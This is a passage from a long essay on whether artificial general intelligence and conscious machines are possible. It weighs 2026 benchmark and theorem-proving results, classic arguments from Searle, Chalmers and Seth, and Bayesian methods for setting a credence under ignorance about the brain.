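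*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists validated such tests on people, and that it is an open question whether the same items measure the same abilities in machines. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties. They found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), so there are no good measurements yet for several of the abilities people argue about most.

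Learning is one ability that did have a hard test, and models went from failing it to passing it in 2026. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Harvey (2026) reports in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that the leading models scored under 1 per cent in March on games that people can always solve. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent in July and its GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November in its *Results* table.

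ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the jump in September. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, which surprised the organisers, who had expected machines to need much more exploration than people. But its score depended heavily on memory. It got 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that memory is a bottleneck, but also suggests that engineers can get around it, at least for the length of a game.

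ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the AI systems of the time also fell below the "competent" level on Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, though this was before the models of autumn 2026.

| Standard | What a system must do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
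| Chen and colleagues | Show broad and expert ability, as individual humans do | Met by February 2026 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | 57 per cent for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| DeepMind's "competent AGI" | Beat the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not met by early 2026 |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Not established in September 2026 |

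Most of this disagreement is about what should count as AGI. Chen et al. and Hendrycks et al. could agree about everything a given model can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Under the behavioural definition, the case that existing systems qualify is strong in some fields but unproven in others.

### New theorems and old weaknesses

The best evidence for current systems comes from mathematics. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, that waves can focus intensely only briefly, so they are usually far less concentrated than at their peak. Human mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension, and a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, followed the next day. Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the key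 to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The result also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in all dimensions.

*OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI published, in the same announcement, a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had often relied on this hypothesis when they expected NP-hard problems to take exponential time. Its refutation makes it even riskier to infer that an NP-hard learning problem would need astronomical resources, as van Rooij and colleagues did.

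Anthropic followed on 2 December with an answer to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling, and an invariant subspace is a smaller flat part of the space that the rule maps into itself. In complex spaces with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every operator has an invariant subspace besides the trivial ones. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether this also holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space physicists use in quantum mechanics. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude showed that it doesn't, by constructing an operator with only the trivial ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three separate proof checkers. The auditors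 also confirmed that the formal statement matches the real problem, because a proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

These results are at least close to Chen and colleagues' third tier, if that tier requires discoveries that few humans could make. But AI systems also fail in ways that a competent professional would not. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are falsehoods presented as fact. One of their sample questions was how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. In later tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, when models failed to give a correct answer, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer 88 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so 58 per cent of the time. This would be a serious fault in a researcher or a doctor. However, some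 models clearly guess less than others, and all three are older than the models that proved the new theorems.

AI systems also struggle with longer projects. R&D World describes AI agents that each spent six days on a piece of research with a budget of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' feedback. Their papers earned scores of "reject" and "strong reject". The agents had to judge for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing. Proving a theorem takes great skill, but somebody else has usually chosen the problem, and a checker can verify the answer.

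### Whether the answers leaked

Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that nobody can model the brain well enough to build AGI, dismiss most test scores as evidence. Models learn from huge amounts of web text, which often includes the test questions and answers. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it because models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a new test that researchers built from code that wasn't public. Landgrebe and Smith add that developers will train towards any test that becomes famous, so its scores gradually stop measuring the intended ability.

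The objection is fair for old public tests, but the programming example supports it less clearly than it seems to. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which made the model look worse than it was. The new test was also deliberately harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so leaked answers explain only part of the drop. In their view, a compromised test is evidence neither that a machine has an ability nor that it lacks it.

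They also predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests because they can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) Taken literally, this was already false when they wrote it, since almost any long sentence a person types to a language model is new. They must mean that machines will fail at problems whose solutions don't resemble anything in the training data.

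Unsolved mathematical problems are the cleanest test of this, because their proofs can't have leaked into the training data. Landgrebe and Smith dated their paper 9 October 2026, and OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture nine days later. OpenAI had already announced in May that a general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics, had settled a prominent problem of Paul Erdős's. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed with ten more results, each with a formal proof. The computing for all ten cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices.

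Landgrebe and Smith could still say that the models recombined techniques from thousands of published papers. The models no doubt did, but human mathematicians do too. A better defence is that mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules, where a program can try many approaches and check each one, whereas their argument was about open environments that keep changing. The theorems don't refute this defence, and neither do the ARC-AGI-3 games, although players have to discover the rules of those games. Companies also announce their successes but seldom say how many problems their models tried and failed to solve, so a proof shows that a system can do something new, but not how reliably.

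Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised a more radical worry in the comments at Daily Nous. He imagined a table that lists a sensible reply to every message anyone could type. A machine that only looked up replies in it would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be impossible to build, since covering every possible message of 100 letters would take more than 10¹⁴¹ entries, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this but thinks the example still shows that giving good answers is not the same as being intelligent. He argued that when we judge another person intelligent, we also rely on knowing that they have a normal human brain.

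He is right that behaviour is evidence of intelligence and doesn't define it. In his example, however, the intelligence belongs to the people who filled in the table. Nobody could have filled in a proof of the local smoothing conjecture before October 2026, so the proof can't be explained that way.

In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that human minds are black boxes, whereas engineers know that language models work by statistically optimising their predictions of the next token. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we needn't suppose that they are intelligent. But engineers know how they trained the models, and can explain only fragments of what the trained networks do. Also, explaining how something thinks doesn't show that it isn't thinking. If neuroscientists eventually explained everything people do in terms of neurons, by Vannacci's reasoning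 we would lose our grounds for calling people intelligent.

Both objections matter a great deal for strong AI in Searle's sense, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, but not much for AGI, which is defined by behaviour.

### The Chinese room

In *Can Computers Think?* Searle asks the reader to imagine being locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The reader knows no Chinese. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes; one might be to put a squiggle next to a squoggle. People outside pass in strings of symbols, and the reader follows the rules and passes other strings out. Unknown to the reader, the strings coming in are questions and the strings going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. The reader still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing the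 reader lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

He also sets out the argument as four premises: brains cause minds; syntax, the form of symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, their meaning; a program consists entirely of syntax; and minds have semantics. He concludes that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the whole system of person, rule book and baskets understands Chinese, while the person is like a computer's processor. Searle answers that the system has no way of getting from syntax to meaning either. In his 1980 paper he added that a person who memorised the rules and worked outdoors would contain the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender of the reply can say that this person's head would contain two minds, one of which speaks English and knows nothing of the other. This sounds bizarre,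 but the example is bizarre too. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers does roughly two trillion sums for each token, which would take a person doing one sum a second more than 60,000 years. Searle thinks that speed and size are irrelevant to his argument, but they may be relevant to whether anyone should trust their intuitions about the room.

According to the robot reply, the symbols would acquire meaning if the computer controlled a robot that could see and handle things. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot's skull, shuffling symbols that come from its cameras. If the robot picks up a hamburger, he receives the symbol for a hamburger and has no idea what caused it. But no single human neuron knows what a hamburger is either. If meaning depends on the connection between symbol and object, the part that handles the symbol may not need to know about that connection.

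Chalmers answered the list of premises with a parody in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Its premises are that recipes are syntactic, that syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and that cakes are crumbly. It would be silly to conclude that nobody can make a cake by following a recipe, because following a recipe is a physical process. Running a program is also a physical process, and the question is whether it is the right kind of process for having a mind.

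Searle wrote that an artefact could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but neither he nor anyone else could list those powers. His argument that running a program isn't enough for a mind doesn't rest on ignorance of the brain, but that ignorance makes it hard to say what would be enough.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers also argued, in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995), that a computer could be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in someone's brain with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain and the person's behaviour carry on as before. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. If the silicon brain isn't conscious, consciousness must have disappeared during the replacements, either suddenly or gradually.

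It is hard to believe that consciousness would disappear suddenly, because replacing a single neuron among 86 billion would then make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it fades, at some stage the person must see only dull pink while sincerely insisting that they see bright red. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but their thinking is impaired, whereas this person reasons perfectly well and is still wrong about almost everything they experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious.

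The argument is about a machine organised like a brain, so it supports emulations far more than language models, which are organised differently. It also assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts. Neurons are living cells that take in nutrients and repair themselves, and there is evidence that some of their firing helps to manage their energy use. A chip that responded exactly as a neuron does might therefore need a metabolism, and a brain made of such chips would be close to a living thing.

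### Whether a mind has to be alive

Seth made a broader case in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025). He thinks people expect intelligent machines to be conscious mainly because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, such as the heartbeat. Its most basic task is to regulate the body to keep it alive, and moods and emotions are how that regulation feels from the inside. The process extends down to the chemistry of individual cells, and the program can't be cleanly separated from the machine that runs it. If consciousness grows out of this process, a computer that simulated all of it would not be conscious, just as a simulated storm would not be wet.

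Seth presents this as a serious possibility rather than a proof. Every being we know to be conscious is alive, but they all also have neurons, contain carbon and descend from earlier organisms, and these features can't all be essential. Schoonen's problem applies here too, because we can't tell which similarities matter without knowing what produces consciousness. Supporters of computer consciousness have the same difficulty when they pick out information processing as the essential feature.

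In "Agnosticism about artificial consciousness" (2025), the philosopher Tom McClelland concludes that nobody should take a side on whether AI can be conscious. All the solid evidence about consciousness comes from humans and other animals. According to one popular theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it to many of its systems at once. Even if experiments confirmed that people report an experience whenever this happens, they wouldn't show whether broadcasting is sufficient for consciousness or produces it only in living tissue, because every human subject has a living brain. The two views make different predictions only about a machine that broadcasts information without being alive, and nobody knows how to check whether such a machine has experiences. McClelland is willing to trust common sense about whether his cat is conscious, but he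 points out that common sense evolved when there were no artificial minds to judge.

Even without proof either way, someone who finds Searle's or Chalmers's argument convincing has reason to think one answer more likely. But McClelland is right that ignorance matters more here than it does for AGI. Spectators didn't need to know any aerodynamics to see that the Wrights' machine had left the ground, and a mathematician can check a machine's proof without knowing how the machine found it. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a machine has a mind. Everything agreed to have a mind has a brain, and nobody knows which properties of brains are responsible. Even a complete account of the human brain might explain everything people do and report without showing whether silicon could take the place of cells.

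Asking an AI system whether it is conscious doesn't help either. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that a certain language model is conscious, and the model then writes that it is. Because it learned from text by people who describe their experiences, it might be 90 per cent likely to write this whether or not it is conscious. The credence should then stay at 0.2. A denial would be just as uninformative if the developer had trained the model to produce one.

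## How to set a level of confidence

Someone who accepts that neuroscientists can't explain the brain still has to decide how probable it is that people can ever build AGI. Probability theory limits how probabilities can fit together but doesn't supply the starting numbers, and some common ways of reasoning from ignorance break its rules. The input probabilities below are illustrative. "Can build" means people could do it with knowledge and resources they can obtain, so a nuclear war that stopped them wouldn't count against it. The examples ignore today's AI systems to isolate the effect of ignorance about the brain.

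### Averaging over hypotheses

A person who doesn't know what human intelligence depends on can list the possibilities, give each a credence, and estimate how likely it is that people can build AGI if that possibility is true. Their overall credence that people can build AGI should be the average of those estimates, weighted by the credence in each possibility. The list has to cover every possibility, so it ends with a *catch-all hypothesis* that the truth is something nobody has thought of yet.

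| What human intelligence depends on | Chance that people can build AGI if so | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computation by neurons | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Finer detail that a computer can still reproduce | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A physical process that no program can imitate | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Something nobody has thought of | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| **Overall credence that people can build AGI** | | **0.96** | **0.88** |

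The first overall figure is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.5, or about 0.96. The chance in the third row is as high as 0.6 because a machine other than a digital computer might use the same process as the brain. Someone who believes in immaterial souls should add a row for that possibility.

Suppose this person reads about how little neuroscientists know and moves 0.17 of their credence from ordinary computation to the catch-all. Their overall credence that people can build AGI falls from 0.96 to 0.88. The fall equals the amount moved times the difference between the two chances, which is 0.17 × (0.99 − 0.5), or about 0.08. This is a real loss of confidence, because the credence that people can't build AGI triples from 0.04 to 0.12, but the person still thinks people can probably build it.

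With these chances, ignorance alone couldn't bring the overall credence below 0.5, because even someone who put all their credence in the catch-all would end up at 0.5. To go lower, they would need a reason to think that the unknown truth would probably prevent AGI, and not knowing the truth isn't such a reason.

### What people should expect to learn

A second rule is about future evidence. A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they expect to have after learning more, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. In symbols, where P(H) is the credence in a claim H and P(H | E) is the credence in H supposing that E is true,

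P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

For example, someone with a credence of 0.88 that AGI is possible might think it 80 per cent likely that neuroscientists will eventually explain the brain by ordinary computation. If such an explanation would raise their credence to 0.95, failure to find one must lower it to 0.6, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88.

Someone who thinks neuroscience will probably show AGI to be much harder than people think should already have lowered their credence. Their credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If their credence is 0.88 and they are 80 per cent sure that it will drop to 0.5, it would have to rise to 2.4 in the remaining cases to keep the average at 0.88, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1.

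Ignorance of how the brain works is a reason to avoid extreme confidence either way about whether strong AI is possible, but it doesn't favour one answer over the other. Suppose a complete neuroscience would leave everyone with a credence of either 0.99 or 0.05. Until it arrives, a consistent person's credence must lie between the two, depending on how likely they think each result is. A credence of 0.9 today would mean being about 90 per cent sure that the result will be 0.99.

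Learning how little neuroscientists understand the brain can still be evidence. If this would lower someone's credence from 0.88 to 0.84, then learning that neuroscientists understand the brain well must raise it, and must raise it to 0.92 if the person had thought the two findings equally likely. It would be inconsistent to lower it in one case and leave it unchanged in the other. The evidence should also affect only people who didn't already have it. An AI researcher who already knew that nobody can fully explain a worm with 302 neurons has no reason to lower their credence further.

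### A search that found no obstacle

Neuroscientists have found nothing in the brain that machines couldn't reproduce or do without. This is stronger evidence that strong AI is possible if they would probably have found such an obstacle had there been one.

An argument from a lack of evidence can be strong if the search for evidence was good. For example, doctors reasonably conclude that a drug is safe when careful trials find no side effects. Logic textbooks call this type of argument a fallacy, and *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the standard example: "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) concludes that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

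Bayes' theorem shows how much difference the search makes. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.2 that the brain contains an obstacle to AGI, and thinks that if it does, there is a 0.6 probability that neuroscientists would have found it by now. Out of 100 such cases, 20 would contain an obstacle, and neuroscientists would have found 12 of them and missed 8. They would also find nothing in the 80 cases without an obstacle, assuming no false alarms. They would therefore find nothing in 88 cases, 8 of which contain an obstacle, so the credence should fall from 0.2 to 8/88, or about 0.09.

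If neuroscience's methods are so immature that they had only a 0.1 probability of finding the obstacle, neuroscientists would have missed it in 18 of the 20 cases. Credence that the obstacle exists should then fall only to 18/98, or about 0.18.

The immaturity of neuroscience matters because it removes most of the reassurance that a good search would have given. But without other evidence, finding nothing can't make an obstacle more likely than it seemed before anyone looked. In this example, the credence in an obstacle would stay at 0.2 if nobody had looked. It would also stay at 0.2 if neuroscientists were equally likely to announce an obstacle whether or not one existed, since their results would then carry no information.

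Hahn and colleagues illustrate the point with a staff picnic. The organiser says that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is very weak evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, he is coming. Suppose he at first seemed as likely to come as not. If the probability that he would have sent his apologies by now, were he not coming, is 0.1, the credence that he is coming should rise only to about 0.53. If that probability is 0.9, the credence should rise to 0.91.

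People seem to be sensitive to how reliable a source is. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate how convincing various arguments were on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments for a positive claim scored only slightly higher than arguments for a negative one, at 4.53 against 4.27. The source's reliability mattered far more, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones.

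A sceptic can point out that neuroscientists have also looked for an explanation of intelligence in terms of ordinary computation and haven't found one. That failure is evidence against ordinary computation, and the same arithmetic shows how much it should lower confidence. If the starting credence in ordinary computation is 0.8, and neuroscientists had a 0.6 probability of finding the explanation by now if ordinary computation is correct, their failure should lower the credence to about 0.62. If that probability was only 0.1, the credence should fall only to about 0.78.

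The worse the methods of neuroscience are, the less its failure to find an obstacle to strong AI counts as evidence that there is none, and the less its failure to explain the brain counts as evidence against strong AI. A sceptic who dismisses the first failure because the methods are too primitive will therefore find it hard to argue that the second is a bad sign. An obstacle could be harder to find than an explanation, but the sceptic would have to say why.

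### Doubt about the argument itself

All these calculations depend on arguments that could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for scientific reports on unlikely disasters, such as the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion has really estimated the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Where X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

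P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence that errors are common in published research. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE retract only about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Philosophical arguments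 about minds and machines are probably less reliable than these papers, since nobody can check them against a data set.

The same formula applies to the arguments about AGI, where X is the claim that people can build it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, so P(X | A) is 0. Suppose someone's other evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in AGI. If they think the argument has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, their credence should be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If they think it has a 50 per cent chance, their credence should be 0.45. Only someone who is nearly sure the argument is sound should consider AGI nearly impossible.

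The formula also limits how confident optimists should be. Someone might hold that AGI is 99.9 per cent likely if Deutsch's argument from the universality of computation is sound, and 80 per cent likely otherwise. If they are 90 per cent sure of the argument, their overall confidence should be about 98 per cent, which is high but leaves about twenty times as much doubt as 99.9 per cent. Ord and colleagues note that the correction lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones. It hardly affects moderate estimates unless the chance of a flaw is large.

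According to Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), if a person is only 99 per cent sure that an argument is sound, it can lower their credence by a factor of 100 at most, however small the probability it gives. Alexander's worst example is a creationist who calculated odds of 10 to the power 4,478,296 against a living cell forming by chance and took them as the odds that God created it. The multiplication may have been correct, but the creationist did not allow for the possibility that the calculation had nothing to do with how life began.

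Alexander says that someone who finds a flaw in an argument should move back towards what they would have believed without it, rather than to 0.5. In a lottery with a billion tickets, for example, doubt about whether the draw is fair shouldn't raise the chance that Bob wins, because nobody has more reason to think it rigged for Bob than for anyone else. Similarly, someone who stops trusting one argument for AGI should rely on their remaining evidence.

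That is easier if the remaining evidence is independent. If two independent arguments each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 4 per cent. But Deutsch's argument and Chalmers's theoretical case for emulation both assume that computers can simulate physical systems. If that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and unrelated flaws raise each argument's chance of failing to 20 per cent, the chance that both fail is about 11 per cent.

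People can overdo this kind of doubt. In *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, an exchange about Alexander's essay, the blogger komponisto complained that people treat extreme probabilities as a sign of bad character. After studying a murder case in detail, komponisto had given a probability of 0.001, then backed down under social pressure although nobody had found a fault in the reasoning. Alexander replied that he had just got two out of ten test questions wrong when he was 96 per cent sure of each. Someone who was right 96 per cent of the time would do that badly on only about 6 per cent of such tests, so the result is modest evidence of overconfidence.

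Both have a point. A general worry about overconfidence is a reason to lower confidence, but people should count it only once. Someone who has already put 0.20 in the catch-all because their list of hypotheses might be incomplete would count that doubt twice if they also marked down the whole calculation for the same reason.

### Why fifty-fifty is not neutral

Many people think that someone who knows nothing about a question should give each side a credence of 0.5. This applies the *principle of indifference*, which holds that alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to favour one over another. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and criticised it in the same chapter.

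The probability that the principle of indifference gives depends on how one divides up the alternatives. Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells Keynes's example of a book whose cover nobody has seen. The cover is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, it gives black and blue 1/2 each, and the three add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

The same happens with AGI. If the alternatives are that people can build it or that they can't, each gets a probability of 1/2. If the alternatives are that a digital computer can be intelligent, that only some other kind of machine can, or that no machine can, the probability that some machine can is 2/3. If there are four alternatives, that nothing prevents AGI or that physics, the brain's complexity or the human soul does, the probability that nothing prevents it is 1/4. Someone could call each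 of these answers neutral.

Applying the principle to each of the five claims from the start of the discussion is even worse, because each claim implies the ones before it. Someone who gave all five claims a credence of 0.5 would have to be certain that if a physical system can be intelligent at all, people will soon build an intelligent computer. Otherwise they should give the first claim a higher credence than the last.

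Dividing the alternatives as finely as possible and treating the smallest pieces as equally likely works for two tossed coins, where each of the four results gets a probability of 1/4. But Norton points out that many cases have no finest division. Colours, for example, form a continuous range, which one can describe by wavelength or by frequency. Because frequency is inversely proportional to wavelength, spreading probability evenly over one spreads it unevenly over the other.

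Forecasts have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster knows only that building AGI will take between 10 and 100 years of steady work. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, the chance of finishing within 50 years is 40/90, or 44 per cent. But the forecaster could instead describe the work by its speed, which is between 1 and 10 per cent of the job per year. Finishing within 50 years requires a speed of at least 2 per cent per year. If every speed in the range is equally likely, the chance of finishing in time is 8/9, or 89 per cent.

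Norton accepts that people shouldn't favour one alternative without a reason, but he denies that they must therefore give the alternatives equal probabilities. A completely ignorant person, he argues, should regard "exactly one of the two coins shows heads" as no better supported than "the first shows heads and the second tails", although it covers twice as many cases. Probabilities can't represent this unless some of the cases are given a probability of zero. So a credence of 0.5 in AGI needs reasons, like any other credence.

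### How much evidence stands behind a number

Two people can have the same credence but very different amounts of evidence. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind an argument its *weight*. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower the argument's probability, but "it will always increase its 'weight'".

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that weight caused trouble for Keynes's theory. If a coin seems equally likely to land heads or tails, and a million tosses then produce almost exactly half heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. The tosses therefore look irrelevant, yet they are obviously worth knowing about. O'Donnell (1992) replies that a small change to Keynes's definition of irrelevance solves the problem, because evidence can then add weight without changing the probability.

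Some philosophers doubt that new evidence always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports Jochen Runde's argument that new evidence can show that our evidence is more limited than we thought. Measurements of signals in the worm *C. elegans* may be an example, because they showed that biologists had learned less from its wiring diagram than many people had assumed.

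Resilience is a related idea, but it concerns how far a credence would move rather than how much evidence supports it. In the earlier example, if the person with an overall credence of 0.96 learned which of the four hypotheses was true, their credence would move to the chance given in that hypothesis's row, and the average move would be about 0.05. For the person with an overall credence of 0.88 and 0.20 in the catch-all, it would be about 0.16. Ignorance of the brain has lowered this person's credence by 0.08 and made the average move about three times as large.

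The resilience of a credence matters to a bet only if the person can learn more before deciding. A ticket that costs $70 and pays $100 if people can build AGI is worth $88 to someone with a credence of 0.88, so it is a good purchase. But if they could first find out whether the catch-all was true, there would be a 20 per cent chance that their credence would fall to 0.5, and they could then avoid an expected loss of $20 by not buying. The information is therefore worth 0.2 × $20, or $4. Someone whose credence would stay at 0.88 whatever they learned should pay nothing for it. People with fragile credences have more reason to fund neuroscience and to avoid decisions they can't reverse.

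### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers think a single probability can't adequately represent ignorance. The philosopher James Joyce holds that when the evidence is vague, a person's credence should be imprecise, meaning that it should be a set of probabilities. The set is like a committee whose members disagree, and the person should be sure only of what every member accepts.

Joyce objects that exact credences express opinions nobody has grounds for. Suppose a coin might have any bias, and someone treats every bias as equally likely. They must then give a credence of exactly 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses. That commits them to thinking this result very slightly more probable than rolling a one with a fair die, though nothing they know about the coin supports such a specific comparison.

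In the AGI example, the least defensible number is the 0.5 chance that people can build AGI if the truth is something nobody has thought of (the catch-all). A person could instead allow any value from 0 to 1. Their overall credence would then range from 0.78 to 0.98 if they gave the catch-all 0.20, but only from about 0.95 to 0.98 if they gave it 0.03. The width of the range equals the credence in the catch-all, so even total ignorance about what would follow from an unknown truth has a limited effect.

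Adam Elga argued in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010) that imprecise credences lead people to make bad decisions. He imagined someone who is offered two bets on a claim, one immediately after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

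Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person with an exact credence will never refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking if the credence is below 0.6 and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 0.4. But if the credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has an expected loss at some values in that range. The usual rules for imprecise credences then allow the person to turn down Bet A and then Bet B.

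A defender can reply that the person should choose a plan for both bets at the start, and that no sensible plan refuses both. Elga answers that once Bet A is gone, it no longer affects what anyone stands to win or lose. It would be strange if a person who had refused Bet A had to accept Bet B, while someone with the same opinions who had never heard of Bet A could refuse Bet B.

Very wide ranges are also hard to narrow with evidence. If the committee includes every possible opinion about a coin, some members will be so stubborn that no number of tosses brings the committee closer to agreement.

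Elga's argument is a good reason to use a single number when making a decision. It is a weaker objection to reporting a range, which shows other people which inputs matter. A range of 0.78 to 0.98 also settles many decisions without further work. For example, everyone on that committee would take Bet B and refuse Bet A.

### How much to leave for what nobody has thought of

If ignorance is the only reason for a low credence in AGI, that low credence must come mainly from the catch-all. The table below shows the overall credence for different inputs, with any probability added to the catch-all subtracted from ordinary computation.

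| Credence in the catch-all | If the chance of AGI under it is 0.1 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, argued in 1970 that scientists should always reserve some probability for the catch-all hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody has proposed. Updating that probability is difficult because Bayes' theorem requires an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Nobody can work out what an unknown theory would predict, so the evidence never clearly confirms or refutes the catch-all.

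In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason to take seriously the possibility that the right theory is one nobody has thought of. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported another, which they hadn't thought of, just as well. His examples include nineteenth-century theories of heredity, such as Charles Darwin's theory that every part of a parent's body sends out tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

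If biologists as good as Darwin missed the right kind of theory, neuroscientists may be missing it now. This is a reason to choose 0.20 over 0.03, or even to go higher. However, Stanford's examples show that unknown truths are common, not that they usually make things impossible. Farmers bred better cattle before anyone understood heredity, and the theory Darwin missed eventually made breeding easier.

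The catch-all for unknown possibilities covers undiscovered simple principles of intelligence that could help us build strong AI, as well as undiscovered obstacles. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey in which experts chose the research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machines. About a third of them included methods that were then completely unknown.

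The history of biology gives a rough idea of how likely it is that the brain depends on unknown physics. Physiologists once knew as little about the heart, the kidneys and the muscles as neuroscientists know about thought, and each organ turned out to work by ordinary physics and chemistry. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, after *n* cases without an exception, the probability that the next case is an exception is 1/(*n* + 2). For ten organs that gives 1/12, or about 0.08. This figure is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because the rule assumes that every rate of exceptions was equally likely at the start, and the brain may be a special organ. It also covers only surprises in basic physics, and the brain could work by ordinary physics but on principles that nobody has imagined.

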